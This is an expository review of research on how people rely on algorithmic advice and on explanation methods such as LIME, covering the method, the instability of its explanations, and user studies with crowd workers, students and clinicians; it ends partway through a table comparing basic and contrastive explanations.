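People may also ignore advice because they are confident in their own judgement. Pálfi and colleagues asked 157 British general practitioners (GPs) to estimate the risk of bowel cancer in 20 hypothetical patients and to give a range around each estimate. The GPs then saw an estimate from QCancer, a risk calculator available in the software that GPs use. The narrower their range, the less they changed their estimate after seeing QCancer's. Such confidence is reasonable if the person knows more than the source of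 the advice, but otherwise it leads to underreliance.

Overconfidence cannot fully explain why people discount advice. Trouche and colleagues describe a study by Soll and Mannes in which people overrated their own ability compared with their advisors'. People gave the advice too little weight, and this overrating did not fully explain why.

Self-confidence also affects whether explanations work. In *I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (2019), Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues had 529 people play a game about sharing restaurant bills. Each round, players ordered either a cheap hotdog or an expensive lobster and split the bill equally with two simulated diners. Lobster was better for the player in any single round, but ordering it could lead the other diners to order lobster later. A program called the Dining Guru recommended what to order, and some players also saw an explanation.

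Players who said beforehand that they were familiar with such games reported more trust in the Dining Guru but followed it less. Explanations persuaded only those who reported very little familiarity. This fits poorly with the long-held view, which is mainly about experienced professionals who reject a model's advice, because explanations in this game did not persuade the players who thought they already knew what to do. Schaffer and colleagues also found that explanations made the more familiar players prone to automation bias, a complacent over-trust in the system.

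Fear of blame is harder to assess, because it can make people either follow or reject advice. In the cattle experiments, experienced participants took about twice as much advice on the most important judgements. Harvey and Fischer interpreted this as a way of sharing responsibility when a mistake would have serious consequences. Swinney had given a similar reason for auditors' reliance on expert systems. A physician might instead avoid a model's advice because "the computer recommended it" would be a poor defence if the patient died.

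People discount advice even when no one will blame them for a wrong answer. The students in Yaniv's study answered privately on a computer, did not have to justify their answers and earned more for being accurate, yet 28 of the 30 gave their advisors a weight below one half.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Many people will follow an algorithm without much explanation. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This held when they estimated a quantity from an image, and when they forecast the popularity of songs or whether people would be attracted to one another. Participants learned little about how the algorithm worked, so they could not have preferred it because they understood its reasons.

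This result and the work on algorithm aversion seem to conflict because the experiments made different comparisons. Logg and colleagues mostly compared advice from an algorithm with advice from another person. The preference for the algorithm weakened when people chose between its estimate and their own. Someone who gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.4 may be giving it more weight than they would give a stranger's, but less than its accuracy justifies.

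People in these experiments also had not watched the algorithm make mistakes, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion especially in people who had. Both findings could be true of the same person, who might begin with a high opinion of an algorithm and lose it after the first obvious error, as the students looking for camouflaged soldiers did.

Whether people accept an algorithm's advice also depends on the type of question. *Recommendation as Generalization* cites earlier work by Logg in which people preferred human experts to algorithms for subjective decisions. This would help explain why people resisted the joke recommender but accepted an algorithm's forecasts of song popularity. People can look up how popular a song became, but whether a joke is funny is up to the person hearing it.

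Researchers disagree partly because they define algorithm aversion differently. According to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, some use the term only when people reject an algorithm that is recognisably better, while others use it for any general disapproval of algorithms. Results can also depend on what is measured. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, people took longer to accept advice from an algorithm than from a person, but agreed with it just as often.

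Finally, experienced forecasters in Logg and colleagues' research relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. The table compares their average weights of advice with those from the other experiments. The tasks varied, so only large differences mean much.

| Experiment | Who received the advice | Source of the advice | Average weight of advice |
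|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey and Fischer | People trained on the task | Other people | Mostly 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Yaniv and Kleinberger | People who learned the correct answers | A poor or a good advisor | 0.26 or 0.52 |
| Yaniv | Students | Other students | 0.27 |
| Logg and colleagues | Lay people | An algorithm | 0.35 to 0.45 |
| Logg and colleagues | National security professionals | An algorithm | 0.15 to 0.30 |
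| Pálfi and colleagues | GPs | A cancer risk calculator | 0.54 |

The GPs are an exception to the pattern of experienced professionals discounting advice. Their average of 0.54 is among the highest in this research, but more than half of their responses were at the extremes. They did not change their estimate at all in 29% of cases, adopted QCancer's estimate outright in 27%, and ended up near the middle in only 12%.

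Pálfi and colleagues also tested whether GPs would follow QCancer more closely if they were told about it. About half of the GPs read that researchers had derived the calculator from the records of 2.5 million patients, and that it could tell patients with cancer from those without about 90% of the time. These GPs did not move detectably further towards its estimates than the GPs who had read nothing, although a simpler analysis gave slight evidence of an effect. Unlike the people choosing jokes, the GPs may already have had a good idea of how such a calculator works. The case descriptions contained only symptoms and risk factors that QCancer uses, so the GPs could see what its estimate was based on. The text also did not explain why QCancer gave a particular patient a high or low risk, which is what a GP who disagreed with the estimate would most need to know.

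## Explaining a classifier so that people can judge it (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016)

MYCIN could display the rule behind its advice, but a model trained on past cases usually has no such rule. A random forest combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees, and someone could read every tree without finding out why the forest flagged a particular patient. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a way to explain such a model without examining its internals, by changing parts of the input and recording how the prediction changes. By January 2025, 21,343 papers had cited LIME, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025).

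The 2016 paper is mainly about classifiers, which are models that sort cases into categories such as "flu" and "not flu". Its premise is that people will not use a model or a prediction they do not trust. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between trusting a prediction and trusting a model. Trusting a prediction means trusting it enough to act on it, which is very close to relying on it. Trusting a model means expecting it to behave reasonably once it is in use. A hospital has to decide whether to trust a model before installing it, and a nurse then has to decide whether to trust each warning it gives. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that both kinds of trust depend on how well people understand the model's behaviour.

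In their main example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and a headache as evidence for flu, and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor who sees these reasons can use their knowledge of flu to accept or reject the prediction. The explanation of a bad prediction should therefore lead the doctor to reject it. This view is closer to Gorry's argument that experts need explanations to correct a program than to the hope of MYCIN's builders that explanations would encourage physicians to accept advice.

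The paper does not always keep to this aim. In another example, a neural network classified an acoustic guitar as an electric one, and LIME highlighted the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that such an explanation increases trust in the classifier even though its top prediction is wrong, because the mistake is reasonable. That may be a good reason to trust the model in general, but this prediction would still mislead anyone who acted on it.

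They also argued that accuracy alone is a poor basis for trusting a model. Developers usually measure accuracy on cases held back from training, but these come from the same source as the training cases and can share their faults. In one example they cite, patients' ID numbers were strongly correlated with the diagnosis in both sets. A model could score well by using the ID number and then fail at another hospital. This would be very hard to notice from the predictions alone, but obvious from an explanation that listed the ID number.

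### How LIME works

LIME explains a prediction by feature importance, which it calculates in four steps:

1. It divides the input into parts that a person can recognise. In a text these are words, and in a photograph they are patches of similar pixels. The model itself may use something less readable, such as long lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words.
2. It makes many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts switched off. It deletes words from a text and greys out patches of a photograph.
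3. It runs the model on every copy and records the output. Because it needs only the output, it works with any classifier.
4. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original, and fits a short linear model to the results. The weights in this linear model are the explanation.

In symbols, if *f* is the original model and *x* is the case to explain, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

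L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

The first term measures infidelity, meaning how badly *g* matches *f* on inputs near *x*. The second measures the complexity of *g*. For a linear model, infidelity is the weighted squared loss

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here *z* is an altered copy, and *z′* is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts of the original remain in the copy. The weight πₓ(z) equals exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω is infinite for any model that uses more than K parts, so the explanation has at most K entries. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so LIME selects K parts with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to zero, and then calculates their weights by least squares.

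A small example with invented numbers shows where the weights come from. Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a three-word online message comes from a discussion group about atheism or one about Christianity.

| Words in the copy | Model's probability of "atheism" |
|---|---|
| "Posting", "Host", "faith" | 0.8 |
| "Host", "faith" | 0.3 |
| "Posting", "faith" | 0.6 |
| "Posting", "Host" | 0.9 |

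Deleting "Posting" lowers the probability by 0.5, so an additive model gives the word a weight of 0.5. "Host" gets 0.2 by the same reasoning. Deleting "faith" raises the probability by 0.1, so its weight is −0.1. With a starting value of 0.2, these weights reproduce all four outputs exactly. A reader can see from the weights that the model classified the message as atheist mostly because of "Posting", a word from the message's header that has nothing to do with atheism.

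LIME also makes copies with several parts missing, and then the fit is rarely exact. With both "Posting" and "Host" deleted, the additive model predicts 0.1, but suppose the classifier actually outputs 0.3 because "Host" makes no difference once "Posting" is gone. Then no set of word weights can match all five outputs. If each missing word halves a copy's weight in the fit, the best fit gives "Posting" 0.43, "Host" 0.13 and "faith" −0.12. The explanation is then slightly unfaithful even to the original prediction, giving 0.78 instead of 0.8. The word weights also depend on which copies LIME happened to make.

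Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that the method does not suit some models. If a classifier labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no selection of patches can explain why, because the colour is everywhere. A linear model may also fit badly when the classifier behaves very irregularly near the case being explained. They suggested estimating how well the linear model fits and showing users the result.

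To test whether LIME's explanations matched what a model had used, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained simple classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words had affected each prediction. On average, LIME found more than 90% of them. This was a fairly easy test, because the models were simple enough to understand without LIME. People are more likely to need explanations of complicated models, for which nobody has a list of the right words to check the explanations against.

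### Different explanations from different runs

Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it gives little weight to copies far from the original, but later researchers often found it unstable. LIME makes its copies at random, so two runs on the same model and case can produce different lists. *Green LIME* (2025) calls this instability the most frequent criticism of the method and points out that it is awkward for a technique intended to increase trust.

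In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one prediction by a random forest that classified breast tumours as benign or malignant. Each run used 1,000 altered copies of the tumour's data and listed the five most important of 30 measurements. Only three measurements appeared consistently, and their order varied between runs.

The lists varied much more for a neural network that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from 25 measurements taken at 24 points in time. Zhou and colleagues measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of entries they shared by the number of distinct entries across both. For lists of five, the average overlap was 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another. Two lists of five have an overlap of 0.25 if they share two entries and 0.11 if they share one. A doctor who requested the explanation twice would therefore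 have seen mostly different reasons the second time.

The explanations vary partly because Lasso has to choose between parts with similar effects, and chance differences in the sample can decide the choice. Zhou, Hooker and Wang tested whether the leading candidate was ahead of the next by more than chance, and made more copies if it was not. With up to 100,000 copies, the overlap for the two patients rose to 1.0 and 0.78. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) also concluded that the 500 copies used in some studies of text classifiers were too few, and that the number needed depends on the dataset.

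More copies make an explanation more repeatable, but not necessarily more faithful. Zhou, Hooker and Wang themselves warned that a linear model with a few entries may not suit a network like the one that predicted sepsis. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) found a related problem using artificial data, for which they knew the features that mattered in each group of cases. LIME often listed features that separated the groups from one another instead of those that decided the outcome within a group. For one case, LIME listed the right features only after they made the neighbourhood it sampled from ten times narrower. Users can rarely tell how wide the neighbourhood should be.

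Instability also varies from case to case. Zhang and colleagues ran LIME 100 times on messages from the newsgroup collection that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had used. LIME chose the same three relevant words every time for one message about encryption, but for a message from the groups about Christianity and atheism, the words differed between runs and many were uninformative. As with the encryption message, explanations were consistent for a model that imitated COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The model used only a dozen or so kinds of information, such as age and number of previous offences.

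LIME's explanations of images depend heavily on how it divides the picture. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) used LIME to explain a neural network's classifications of scanned invoices, budgets and forms. They ran LIME repeatedly and measured how consistently it ranked the parts of a page by importance, using a correlation that equals 1 when the ranking is always the same. Two standard methods of dividing photographs, Quickshift and SLIC, gave 0.43 and 0.79. Dividing the page into the blocks of text found by character-recognition software gave 0.93.

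The choice also affected whether people could find a fault in the model. Many of the documents carried identification codes that happened to match their category, so the network could use the code as a shortcut. In 15 of the 60 documents that Telnoff and colleagues examined, the version based on blocks of text ranked the code as the most important part of the page. In ten of those, SLIC merged the code with its surroundings and ranked it about 39th on average. Someone who saw only the SLIC explanation would probably have missed the shortcut. SLIC was also more consistent than Quickshift but matched the network's behaviour less closely, so consistency is not a reliable sign of fidelity.

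*Inpainting Insights* (2026) did not find the serious instability that some other recent tests have found. It ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images and compared the rankings of the ten most important patches. The average agreement was 0.889, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

A nurse would ordinarily see the result of only one run. She would not know that another run might have listed age instead of diabetes, and either list could make her feel that she understood the warning. A developer could make LIME reuse the same random numbers so that it always returned the same list, but this would only hide the variation. If the nurse did see two different lists, she might reasonably doubt the model as well as the explanation. Knab and colleagues note in their survey that people who see explanations vary cannot tell whether the explanation method or the model is at fault.

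### Choosing which cases to show

People learn little about a model as a whole from one explanation, and few will read hundreds. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore developed SP-LIME, which selects a small set of cases that together cover the features the model uses most. "SP" stands for "submodular pick", where "submodular" means that each case adds less as the set grows.

SP-LIME first runs LIME on every available case. For text, the importance of a word is the square root of the sum of its absolute weights across all the explanations. The coverage of a set of cases is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of their explanations, with each word counted once. SP-LIME starts with the case that has the highest coverage, then repeatedly adds the case that increases coverage most, until it reaches the number of cases the person is willing to read. Finding the best set would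 take too long, but this method always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

Suppose there are three messages, and every word in their explanations has a weight of 1. The first explanation contains "Posting" and "Host", the second "Posting" and "Re", and the third "God" and "church". "Posting" appears twice, so its importance is √2, or about 1.41, and every other word has an importance of 1. The words in the first two explanations each add up to 2.41, and those in the third add up to 2. If SP-LIME starts with the first message, the second would add only 1, for "Re", because "Posting" is already counted, while the third would add 2. SP-LIME therefore picks the third, and the reader sees two different aspects of the model's behaviour instead of seeing "Posting" twice.

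SP-LIME selects predictions regardless of whether they are right or would surprise a person. It is therefore suited to inspecting a model before use, and does not help a nurse decide about a particular patient. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin left open how to apply it to photographs, where a patch in one picture has no obvious counterpart in another.

### Tests with simulated users

Before recruiting people, Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simulated users, simple programs that followed a fixed rule. In the first test, they randomly labelled a quarter of the features in the book and DVD reviews untrustworthy. They counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing these features changed it. The simulated user had only LIME's explanation, and rejected the prediction if removing the untrustworthy features changed the output of LIME's linear model. Simulated users with LIME's explanations identified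 trustworthy predictions better than those with any of three other kinds of explanation.

This is the only experiment in the paper about trusting individual predictions. It confirms that LIME's explanations contained the necessary information, but the simulated users always read them correctly and already knew which features were untrustworthy. A prediction counted as trustworthy if it stayed the same without those features, even if it was wrong, so the test did not measure appropriate reliance.

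In the second test, the simulated user had to choose between two models. The researchers added ten meaningless features to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 20% of the reviews in one category and 10% in the other, but in the test data it was equally common in both. The researchers then trained pairs of random forests that were almost equally accurate on the validation data but differed in accuracy by at least five percentage points on the test data. The user counted how many of each forest's predictions depended on meaningless features that had appeared in the explanations, and chose the forest with fewer such predictions. Over 800 runs, SP-LIME led to the better forest more often than the other methods did. Its advantage over LIME with randomly selected cases was largest when the user saw only a few explanations.

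### Choosing and repairing a text classifier

The first experiment with people used messages from newsgroups about Christianity and atheism. A classifier trained on them learned to rely on accidental features of the collection. The word "Posting", for example, appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. The researchers trained a second classifier after removing many such features by hand. To test how well each classifier worked outside the newsgroups, they collected 819 web pages about each subject.

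| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The worse of the two classifiers had the higher test accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which one would work better in the real world. The workers knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each saw six messages, with up to six important words from each classifier shown side by side. They tended to choose the better classifier, and did so most often when LIME had produced the explanations and SP-LIME had selected the messages.

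Every worker saw an explanation of some kind, so the experiment cannot show how well people would have chosen from the messages and predictions alone. The researchers mention an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same collection without noticing its serious problems. This makes it more likely that the explanations helped, but comparing the workers with a group that saw no explanations in the same experiment would have given better evidence.

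The choice was also unusually easy to make from explanations, because one classifier relied on words that plainly had nothing to do with religion. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, gave people a similar choice between two classifiers of Amazon reviews, one of which was worse because it had too little training. On a scale where 1 meant a confident right choice and −1 a confident wrong one, people with LIME's explanations scored −0.02 on average, and people who saw randomly highlighted words scored 0.02. None of the other methods did significantly better than random highlighting. People can probably recognise a classifier that relies on irrelevant evidence more easily than one that uses relevant evidence badly.

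In their second experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers to repair the worse newsgroup classifier. Ten people each saw ten messages with explanations and marked words that the classifier should not use. The researchers removed each person's words and retrained the classifier, producing ten new classifiers. Five people then repeated the task on each of these, and five more on each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers in the third round.

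Accuracy on the web pages improved, although none of the workers knew the pages existed. Each round took a person 3.6 minutes on average. The improvement was greater when SP-LIME chose the messages than when they were chosen at random, and the workers removed more words (about 200, compared with 157). They also largely agreed on which words to remove, with at least half of them marking 174 of the 200. This is strong evidence that explanations can help people without technical training to correct a model. The workers needed only to judge which words were relevant to religion, which they could do better than the classifier.

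### Huskies, wolves and snow

In the third and best-known experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

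The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, and answered again.

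| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a cue it might use | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly helped students identify the snow. Nearly half had already suspected it, but Ribeiro and colleagues report that these students also had other theories and were much more certain afterwards. The fall in trust is harder to interpret. The students saw the two mistakes again, and being asked the same questions a second time may have suggested that they should reconsider. No comparison group saw the mistakes again without explanations.

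More importantly, none of the students saw a good classifier. If the explanations had made people more suspicious of every classifier, trust in this one would have fallen in the same way. The researchers acknowledged that the sample was small, but a larger one would not have solved this problem.

Later experiments included good models for comparison and found weaker effects. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling models that identify dog breeds. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). With three kinds of highlighting, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on the background. Most participants noticed that the highlighting was in the wrong place, yet some still recommended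 the bad model.

In a follow-up with 200 people, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) warned only some participants that a model might rely on a false cue (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*). Participants who weren't warned gave a bad model a median rating of 4 when they saw only its predictions, and 3 when they also saw an explanation. The lower rating was an improvement, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and the researchers concluded that none of the explanations led these participants to reject the model conclusively.

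Neither of these experiments with people tested LIME, so they don't directly contradict the 2016 result, but they suggest that the husky experiment was favourable to explanations. The snow was easy to see, and asking students how the classifier worked encouraged them to look for a cue. An engineer inspecting a real model may not know to look for one, and some false cues, such as a slight blur in the background, are hard to see even in a highlighted image.

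### Judging a model and acting on its prediction

In all three experiments with people, the right response was to distrust a model, choose a different one or repair it. The results are therefore evidence that explanations can keep people from relying on a bad model. The paper's premise is the opposite problem, that people rely too little on useful models, which Ribeiro and colleagues assumed and did not test.

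None of the paper's experiments measured whether people act on a single correct prediction that surprises them. Measuring this would have required a judge-advisor experiment with both right and wrong predictions, and explanations for only some of them. The doctor with the flu patient was an illustration, and no doctors took part in the study.

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaced LIME's weighted lists with rules that state conditions sufficient for a prediction. People who saw these rules predicted the model's behaviour on new cases more precisely and with less effort than people who saw linear explanations or none. This tested their understanding of the model, which the 2016 experiments had measured only by whether students named snow as a feature the classifier might be using. But people who can predict what a model will do may still decide not to act on its predictions.

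LIME's lists can also be convincing when the model is wrong. In another of their experiments, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni showed people only the three words that counted most for a confident prediction and asked them to guess the category. LIME had the best overall score of the nine methods tested. For Amazon reviews, it scored 0.74 when the model was right and 0.64 when it was wrong, again on a scale from −1 to 1. The words fitted the predicted category almost as well when the model was wrong, so a person who saw only those words would have had little reason to reject the wrong predictions.

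Another reason success with bad models may not carry over to surprising predictions is that LIME relies on people comparing a model's reasons with what they already know. The crowd workers were right that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, and the students were right that snow does not make a dog a wolf. But when a correct prediction surprises a nurse, her knowledge may be incomplete. Suppose the model warns of a heart attack because of an old diagnosis that she considers irrelevant. If she is right, the explanation exposes a fault in the model, but if she is wrong, it gives her a reason to reject a correct warning.

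## Predictions that contradict what the person expected (2016 to 2026)

A prediction can change what a nurse does only if it differs from what she already thinks. She then has to work out whether she or the model is wrong. The long-held view is that people reject surprising advice unless they can see good reasons for it, so it is mainly about these cases.

A model's prediction can surprise a clinician, and so can the reasons given for it. Suppose the model predicts a heart attack. If she thought the patient was well and the explanation lists two old diagnoses she overlooked, the prediction is unexpected but the reasons make sense. If she already feared a heart attack and the explanation lists the patient's postcode, she expected the prediction but not the reasons. Both cases violate her expectations, but they can affect her decision differently.

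### How often a surprising prediction is right

Whether people should follow surprising advice depends partly on how often they and the model are right. In the student dropout experiment by Spillner and colleagues, participants' first answers were right 65.5% of the time. The model was right on 11 of the 15 tasks, or 73.3%. If their errors were independent, the cases would divide like this:

| | Model is right | Model is wrong |
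|---|---|---|
| Person is right | 48.0% | 17.5% |
| Person is wrong | 25.3% | 9.2% |

There were only two possible answers, so when the person and the model disagreed, exactly one of them was right. They would disagree in 42.8% of cases, and the model would be right in about 59% of those (25.3/42.8). A participant with no other information should therefore switch to the model's answer whenever they disagree, even though about four in ten of those switches would be mistakes.

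Dividing the model's odds of being right by the person's gives the same figure more quickly. The model's odds are 73.3 to 26.7, or 2.75, and the person's are 65.5 to 34.5, or 1.90. The ratio is 1.45 to 1, or about 59%.

The same method shows why experts may be right to ignore a good model. If a model is right 80% of the time and a nurse is right 90% of the time, the model is right in only 31% of their disagreements. If the nurse is no better than a coin toss, the model is right in 80% of them. A low switch rate can therefore indicate underreliance in a beginner but good judgement in an expert using the same model.

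People and models both tend to fail on hard cases, so their errors are rarely independent. When their errors overlap more, they disagree less often, but the more accurate of the two is right in a larger share of the disagreements. If the participants and the model had been wrong on the same case 15% of the time instead of 9.2%, the model would have been right in 62.5% of disagreements.

After seeing the model's advice, participants were right 72.3% of the time, slightly less often than if they had copied the model on every task. To do better than copying, they needed a way to tell which of the model's surprising predictions were wrong. Explanations could in principle provide one, but much of the research has measured whether explanations restore trust after a surprise.

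### Lower grades than students expected

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) tested this with students' grades. The idea came from a large university class in which some students discovered that their teaching assistant graded more harshly than others. The instructor reassured them by announcing a statistical adjustment to make the grades fair, but they were upset again when the instructor showed them the original and adjusted grades.

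The experiment took place in an online course, where students graded one another's essays as well as their own. An algorithm combined the grades from a student's peers and adjusted them for each grader's bias and accuracy. Kizilcec randomly assigned 103 students to see different amounts of information with the result:

- 39 students saw one sentence, which gave the grade and described it as the one they had received from their peers.
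- 34 students also read that a statistical procedure had adjusted the grade for easy or harsh graders and for how proficient the graders were.
- 30 students read this explanation and also saw the raw grades from their peers and how the algorithm had adjusted them.

Kizilcec took the grade that students had given themselves as their expectation, and counted an expectation violation if the grade they received was more than two points lower. On the page that displayed the received grade, students also answered four questions about the grading, and Kizilcec averaged their answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

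| Information shown with the grade | Trust when the grade was lower than expected | Trust when it was about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Explanation of the procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Explanation and raw grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed students trusted the system much less than the others did when they were shown only one sentence about it. The two groups trusted it about equally when the procedure was explained, but disappointed students again trusted it less when the explanation also included the raw grades.

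Kizilcec argues that people mostly ignore information about a system when it does what they expect, but examine that information closely when the result disappoints them. They may then accept a bad result if they think the procedure was fair. The raw grades may have drawn students' attention back to the result or confused them. Students who saw the grades did report understanding the system less well than those who read only the explanation, but Kizilcec points out that some may have found it easier to say they did not understand the grade than to accept it.

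Kizilcec's 103 students were split among six groups, so each group had about 17 on average. With groups this small, the rise in trust from 3.02 to 3.72 among disappointed students is only about 1.7 times its standard error, and chance could plausibly account for it. About 40% of the narrowing of the gap came from lower trust among students whose grades met their expectations (3.70, down from 4.18), although Kizilcec did not find that information affected this group.

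The trust score also combines trust with perceived understanding. One of its four questions asked how well students understood the way the system computed their grade, and the others asked about fairness, accuracy and trust in their peers. An explanation could therefore raise the score just by making students feel better informed, so the score can't test the long-held view that feeling informed is a cause of trust.

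Students also could not reject the grade, so the study measured their attitude to a result, not whether they would rely on advice. The explanation also described the adjustment favourably, as a correction for unfair graders. Kizilcec thought this might be necessary for students to respond well. If so, they may have been responding to the reassurance more than to the information.

### Too few matches and too many

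Very few of Kizilcec's students had underestimated their grade, so the study could not examine pleasant surprises. *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?* (2026) examined both pleasant and unpleasant ones. Yuan Sun of the University of Florida led this experiment, in which 227 single people in the United States used a fictitious dating site. According to Penn State's *To explain or not?*, the site told users that it normally generated five "Top Picks" for each person, and then showed them two, five or ten. Some users received a detailed explanation of the algorithm, some a concise one and some none.

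When the site found more or fewer matches than it had promised, detailed explanations increased people's trust and their feeling that they understood the algorithm. When it found exactly the five it had promised, concise explanations worked better. Penn State gives a slightly different account, reporting that a simple explanation was enough for people who were pleasantly surprised to see ten matches.

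People may want even good news explained because they are unsure what it means. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, suggests that users who get unexpectedly few matches may think something is wrong with them, while those who get many may decide their criteria are too broad.

More detail helped disappointed users in the dating experiment, which seems to contradict Kizilcec's finding, perhaps because the two studies added different kinds of detail. The dating site gave more information about how its algorithm worked, whereas Kizilcec's most detailed version added the individual grades behind a disappointing result, which probably gave students something new to object to. The dating experiment also had about 25 people in each of its nine conditions, so small differences between concise and detailed explanations are uncertain.

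Nobody could know how many matches the dating site should have found, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra trust was deserved. Like Kizilcec's experiment, it measured self-reported attitudes.

### When the reasons are the surprise

An explanation can also violate a person's expectations when the prediction alone would not. For *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) built the E-meter, a program that estimated how positive or negative people felt from what they wrote about an experience. One version showed only the overall estimate. Another also coloured each word to show whether the program associated it with a good or bad mood.

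The coloured words were a high-fidelity explanation. The program used a linear model that added up the contributions of whichever of its 600 words appeared in the text, so the colours showed nearly everything it did.

The effect of the colours depended on what people already believed about the program. They helped people who had no theory of how it worked, and reassured those who thought it was behaving oddly. But people who already had a coherent theory noticed mistakes in how the program coloured individual words, and some lost confidence in it. For example, someone who wrote "I finally finished my horrible project" might be satisfied with a positive overall estimate until they saw "horrible" in red and realised that the program hadn't reached the estimate in the way they expected.

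Springer and Whittaker say transparency undermined users' confidence here, but some of that confidence was probably undeserved. On test data, the model's estimates were off by an average of about 16 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and it accounted for only a quarter of the variation in people's moods. Learning that it misread words may have given users a more accurate opinion of it.

E-meter users also knew how they felt, so they could check the program's estimate immediately. A nurse can't check a heart attack forecast this way. If the model's reasons look strange to her, she may not be able to tell whether it is wrong or has detected something she doesn't know about.

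A surprising conclusion can lead a person to accept or reject a model's advice, and so can surprising reasons. If a warning surprises her but the reasons are familiar, she may accept it because they remind her of something she missed, or reject it because she has already considered all of them. In the second case, she understands the explanation, but it gives her no reason to change her mind.

A clinician may reject a warning, rightly or wrongly, because the model's reasons are unfamiliar and look like a fault. Doctors have found some models' reasons implausible. She might instead accept the warning because she assumes the model has discovered something she does not know, but then she risks following a model that has learned something irrelevant. Even if she understands the explanation, she cannot tell from it which situation she is in. She needs verification, such as another test or evidence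 that the pattern also holds for other patients.

### Why this and not that

When a model's prediction surprises people, they often want to know why it did not predict what they expected. A contrastive explanation gives the reasons the model made one prediction instead of another, which philosophers and psychologists call the foil. If a nurse expected "low risk" and the model predicts "high risk", low risk is the foil. A list of everything that contributed to the prediction may not show her why the model didn't predict low risk.

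Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of context on users' views about explanations for decision-tree predictions*, developed a way to generate these explanations. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions, and the answers lead along a path to a prediction. One of their trees predicted the risk of heart disease. To explain why it had not predicted low risk for a patient, their program followed these steps:

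1. It found the patient's path through the tree, which took account of his age, sex and two measures of cholesterol.
2. It calculated the probability of low risk at each point on the path, using only the answers up to that point.
3. It found the answer that reduced this probability most, and named it as the reason.

For one man aged between 43 and 60, the probability of low risk was about 60% before his total cholesterol was used in the tree, and zero afterwards. The explanation was therefore that most such men are at low risk, but his high total cholesterol ruled this out. A basic explanation would have listed his age, sex and both cholesterol measures without showing which one ruled out low risk.

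In an experiment with 83 people, Maruf and colleagues tested a related kind of explanation, which addressed what someone might reasonably expect from the data. Some participants imagined that they directed a childcare centre and had a model that predicted which children would get a place. The others worked with a model that predicted which customers would leave a telecommunications company. In the childcare task, the model predicted priority for a child who already had good childcare, although only 11% of such children received priority and 54% went on the waiting list. The contrastive explanation gave these figures, then added that children with good childcare almost always got priority if their health was average and their parents had demanding jobs.

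Participants guessed the outcome, saw the model's prediction and then compared a basic and a contrastive explanation side by side. They rated from 1 to 5 how well each one helped them understand the model's reasoning and how willing they would be to act on the prediction.

| Task and prediction | Understanding with basic explanation | Understanding with contrastive explanation | Willingness to act with basic explanation | Willingness to act with contrastive explanation |
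|---|---|---|---|---|
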